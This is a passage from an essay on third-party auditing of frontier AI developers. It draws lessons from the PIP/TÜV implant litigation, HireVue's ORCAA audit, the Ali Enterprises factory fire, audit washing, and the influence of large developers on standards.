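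French courts took many years to settle whether TÜV was liable. A lower court ordered it to pay in 2013, but an appeal court cleared it in 2015. In 2021 the Aix court ordered it to pay €3,000 to each of more than 13,000 women, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). The Cour de cassation confirmed in 2023 that TÜV had failed in its duties of control and vigilance. In January 2026, almost 16 years after the discovery, a court in Toulon made the first final awards, giving 371 women between €6,000 and €47,000 each.

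TÜV's lawyer complained that the victims were pursuing the certifier although PIP had committed the fraud. But PIP no longer exists and its founder died in 2019, so victims may have nobody to claim from if certifiers aren't liable. This is a good reason to make certifiers liable, but it doesn't show that liability improves inspections. A judgment that arrives 16 years later is a weak deterrent for the managers who plan this year's inspections.

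Liability also has drawbacks. In *French PIP/TÜV decision*, the law firm CMS expects certification to become slower and more expensive. Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019) warns of extra strain on a system that already had too few certifiers. Frontier AI has very few qualified auditors, and heavy liability could drive some of them away.

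Whether the women who received PIP's implants would have been safer without any certification depends on what would have replaced it. TÜV's inspections made little difference if PIP could have sold the implants anyway, but they helped PIP sell far more if surgeons and foreign authorities relied on the European mark.

### Audits as publicity

*AI Audit Washing and Accountability* (Goodman and Trehu, 2022) examines whether audits make companies answerable for the harm their algorithms do. "Audit washing", like greenwashing, is taking credit without doing the work that would justify it, in this case credit for an audit. An inadequate audit can also create a "permission structure" for a badly designed system (*AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, the think-tank version published by the German Marshall Fund).

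One of its examples is privacy settlements with the US Federal Trade Commission, which often require a company to hire an outside assessor to check its practices against the company's own goals. Google submitted an assessment that suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against its services during the same period and some rulings suggested that it had broken wiretapping law.

A company can also benefit from an audit that criticises it. Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit in 2018, and two years later the auditors published a harsh 89-page report. The company called it the beginning of a journey and declined to promise every change the auditors wanted. Goodman and Trehu accept that these auditors were independent, but nothing obliged Facebook to follow their advice.

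The best-documented AI case is HireVue, an American company whose software scores job applicants on recorded interviews and games. HireVue hired O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), which carried out its audit in April and May 2020. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers one use of the software, ready-made assessments for early-career applicants. ORCAA interviewed HireVue's staff and outsiders, including groups representing minority and neuro-atypical applicants, and reviewed the company's documentation. It didn't examine the code or the training data, according to The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021), though HireVue said it hadn't restricted the auditors' access.

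HireVue announced the results in January 2021 in a post by its chief data scientist, Zuloaga (2021), in *Industry leadership*. The post differs from ORCAA's report in several places:

| | ORCAA's report | HireVue's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of assessment | Not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business | "Representative" |
| Main finding | "The assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues" | The same words, but with "HireVue" inserted before "assessments" inside the quotation marks |
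| Limits | Not a comprehensive audit; excludes assessments built for particular clients; ORCAA didn't verify that HireVue had made the planned repairs | Doesn't mention these limits |

In ORCAA's report, "the assessments" means the ready-made ones ORCAA examined. The extra word could lead a reader to think the finding covers everything HireVue sells.

HireVue replied to critics that it had published the report and that its announcement specified the use ORCAA had examined. Both points are true, which makes this a fairly mild case. The audit also prompted an analysis of the about 5% of videos that went to a human reviewer because they contained too little for the software to score. The share sent to review differed between ethnic groups, mainly because of very short answers, so HireVue began scoring short answers automatically, which closed the gap. ORCAA didn't report whether the affected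 applicants then got more interviews.

Stating the audit's scope did not prevent audit washing in this case. ORCAA put the limits clearly on the first page of its report, but HireVue's announcement left them out. Publishing the full report helped more, because journalists could compare it with the announcement. Nobody has shown that employers bought the software because of the announcement or that it harmed any applicants, so the case is evidence only of misleading publicity.

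Auditors could also insist on the right to correct a client's public description of their work. ORCAA's founder, Cathy O'Neil, told The Markup she couldn't comment on the HireVue audit. Apollo suggests licensing auditors, but that would mainly stop lax auditors from giving approval that isn't deserved. ORCAA's report was careful, and the problem was its client's careless description of it.

### When responsibility shifts to the auditor

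Apollo also worried that developers might do less safety work because they expected auditors to catch any problems. In the earlier example, auditors pass 60% of unsafe systems, so if this raised the share of unsafe systems from 30% to above 50%, more of them would reach the public than without audits. A smaller increase, to 40%, would leave 24 unsafe systems in use instead of 30, and a 25% increase in use would then cancel the benefit.

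Several organisations each had some responsibility for safety at the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi. On 20 August 2012 the factory received a certificate under SA8000, a private standard for working conditions. On 11 September a fire there killed more than 250 people.

*Time Line of the Ali Enterprises Case*, by the labour rights group Clean Clothes Campaign, describes how the certification worked. Social Accountability International, an American organisation, had written the standard, and a related body accredited certifiers. The accredited certifier was RINA, an Italian company, which never visited the factory and hired an unaccredited firm to inspect it in June and July 2012.

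Whatever started the fire, the building was hard to escape. According to the campaign's account of a federal investigation, there were no fire alarms, the two exits on the second floor were permanently locked, and grids covered the windows. An illegally built wooden mezzanine burned quickly and blocked the stairs. Survivors said managers had threatened to dismiss them if they didn't lie to auditors about working conditions. According to OECD Watch, a later complaint alleged that RINA should also have identified child labour and forced overtime.

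RINA (2018) responded that the factory had met the standard during the inspection and that conditions had changed in the following two months. Such changes could certainly explain a locked door, but the missing alarms and the mezzanine are harder to explain that way. The inspection report would show what the inspectors recorded, but RINA said it couldn't release the report for legal reasons.

After the fire, RINA blamed the government for not following up its own inspections, while the two standards bodies said RINA was solely responsible for the certificate. Seven years later, according to the OECD, mediation between RINA and a group of victims and campaigners produced settlement terms, but RINA refused to sign. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit* reports that the settlement would have paid the families and required better auditing. Italy's government contact point for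 such complaints then recommended a humanitarian gesture and more careful checks in risky countries. RINA answered in 2021 that it would arrange scholarships for Pakistani schoolchildren, but rejected liability and declined to apologise.

In a statement carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Pakistan*, campaigners argue that the certificate removed any incentive for the owners, or for the factory's main customer, the German retailer KiK, to improve safety. This is only partly convincing, because the certificate was three weeks old, too recent to have caused much neglect. The stronger version of the argument is that customers who accept certificates stop inspecting factories themselves, but the timing of this certificate can't prove that.

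An expiry date wouldn't have helped either, since few certificates expire within three weeks. Expiry dates protect against gradual change, such as an AI developer updating a model, but not against an inspection that was wrong from the start. Clean Clothes Campaign wants companies and auditors to publish all their inspection reports. If they had done so before the fire, workers at Ali Enterprises could have seen any false statements about exits or alarms, though they would still have needed a safe way to report them. After the fire, the standards bodies banned subcontracted inspections in Pakistan and, according to RINA, strengthened the rules on fire safety. Nobody has shown how many unsafe factories these changes identified.

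Outside auditors could lead AI developers to cut their own safety work, but this is still a hypothesis. METR's exchanges with Anthropic provide some evidence against it, because METR's questions prompted the company to look more closely at its own training.

### Audits as a defence in court

A developer might also use an audit as a legal defence after an accident, which could weaken its existing incentives to adopt safeguards. In the earlier example about deterrence, a safeguard cost $20 million and reduced the developer's expected losses from accidents by $25 million, so the developer adopted it without any audit. Suppose courts treat a successful audit as a partial defence, so the safeguard reduces those losses by only $15 million. If the risk of auditors catching the missing safeguard adds an expected penalty of $3 million, adopting the safeguard saves the developer $18 million in total.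 This is less than the $20 million cost, so the developer drops the safeguard.

An audit can also be used against the company. O'Neil told The Markup that the most common reason she failed to get an auditing job was that a company's lawyers feared losing "plausible deniability" if she found a problem the company couldn't fix. If such companies avoid audits and confident ones seek them, the companies that can use an audit as a legal defence will mostly be those that expected to pass.

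California treats an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence, which limits how much an audit can protect a developer from liability. The rule is too new for anyone to know how courts will apply it. The more an audit protects a developer, the stronger the case for holding the auditor liable for carelessness, so that victims who lose a claim against the developer can sue the auditor instead. So far, the claim that audits will help AI developers escape responsibility is based on argument rather than decided cases.

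### Attention to what can be audited

Michael Power, a British accounting scholar, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that as auditing spreads, organisations rearrange their work to make it easy to audit, and auditors increasingly check systems of control instead of the work itself. This can produce reassuring paperwork that reveals little about quality. TÜV's inspectors, for example, approved PIP's procedures for years while the company was filling implants with the wrong gel.

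New York City's hiring law is the closest AI example. Gerchick et al. (2025) collected 116 bias audits conducted under the law and note that even some auditors who did such work have argued that the audits aren't full evaluations of the tools. For example, the required calculation leaves out disability, but that isn't evidence that the audits have led employers to give disability less attention.

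A frontier developer could face the same temptation. Suppose a safety researcher prevents one unit of expected harm by working on a subject auditors examine, and two units by working on a subject they don't. Moving ten researchers to the audited subject would prevent ten more units of harm there and twenty fewer elsewhere, so total risk would rise while the audit results improved. Nobody has documented this at a frontier developer, and it would be hard to detect because auditors don't examine the work that loses researchers.

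One safeguard is for auditors to publish a list of what they didn't examine, so that readers don't assume those things were approved. Another is to leave part of each audit open. A developer that can't predict what auditors will look at has less reason to concentrate on a few subjects, though the audits also become harder to compare. Bogen recommends using exploratory investigations to find new risks alongside precise tests that confirm particular facts. She also wants the rules to define in advance what would count as a box-ticking exercise. These proposals are sensible but still need testing.

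### Standards that favour large developers

The largest developers have the most staff and expertise to offer in deciding what auditors check. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that current approaches to AI auditing can be "actively harmful" and that industry-led standards lack credibility and undermine other efforts. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) cites Power's later work for the related point that trust in auditing develops through continuing dealings between auditors and others, under economic, regulatory and political pressure.

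Large developers could increase risk by favouring tests that their own models already pass and leaving out dangers they handle badly. They could also make audits too expensive for smaller competitors. A $3 million audit would cost 0.6% of revenue for a company earning $500 million, but 15% for one earning $20 million. If the smaller company were more careful, driving it out of the market would make the remaining products less safe on average.

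Illinois avoids most of this burden by exempting companies with less than $500 million in revenue, although a small company can still build a dangerous model. The standards boards that Manheim and colleagues propose could reduce large developers' influence if board members were independent and smaller companies could object to costly requirements. Anthropic and OpenAI's support for the Illinois law isn't evidence that they shaped it to their advantage, and no study has yet shown that AI audit standards have driven out a safer competitor.
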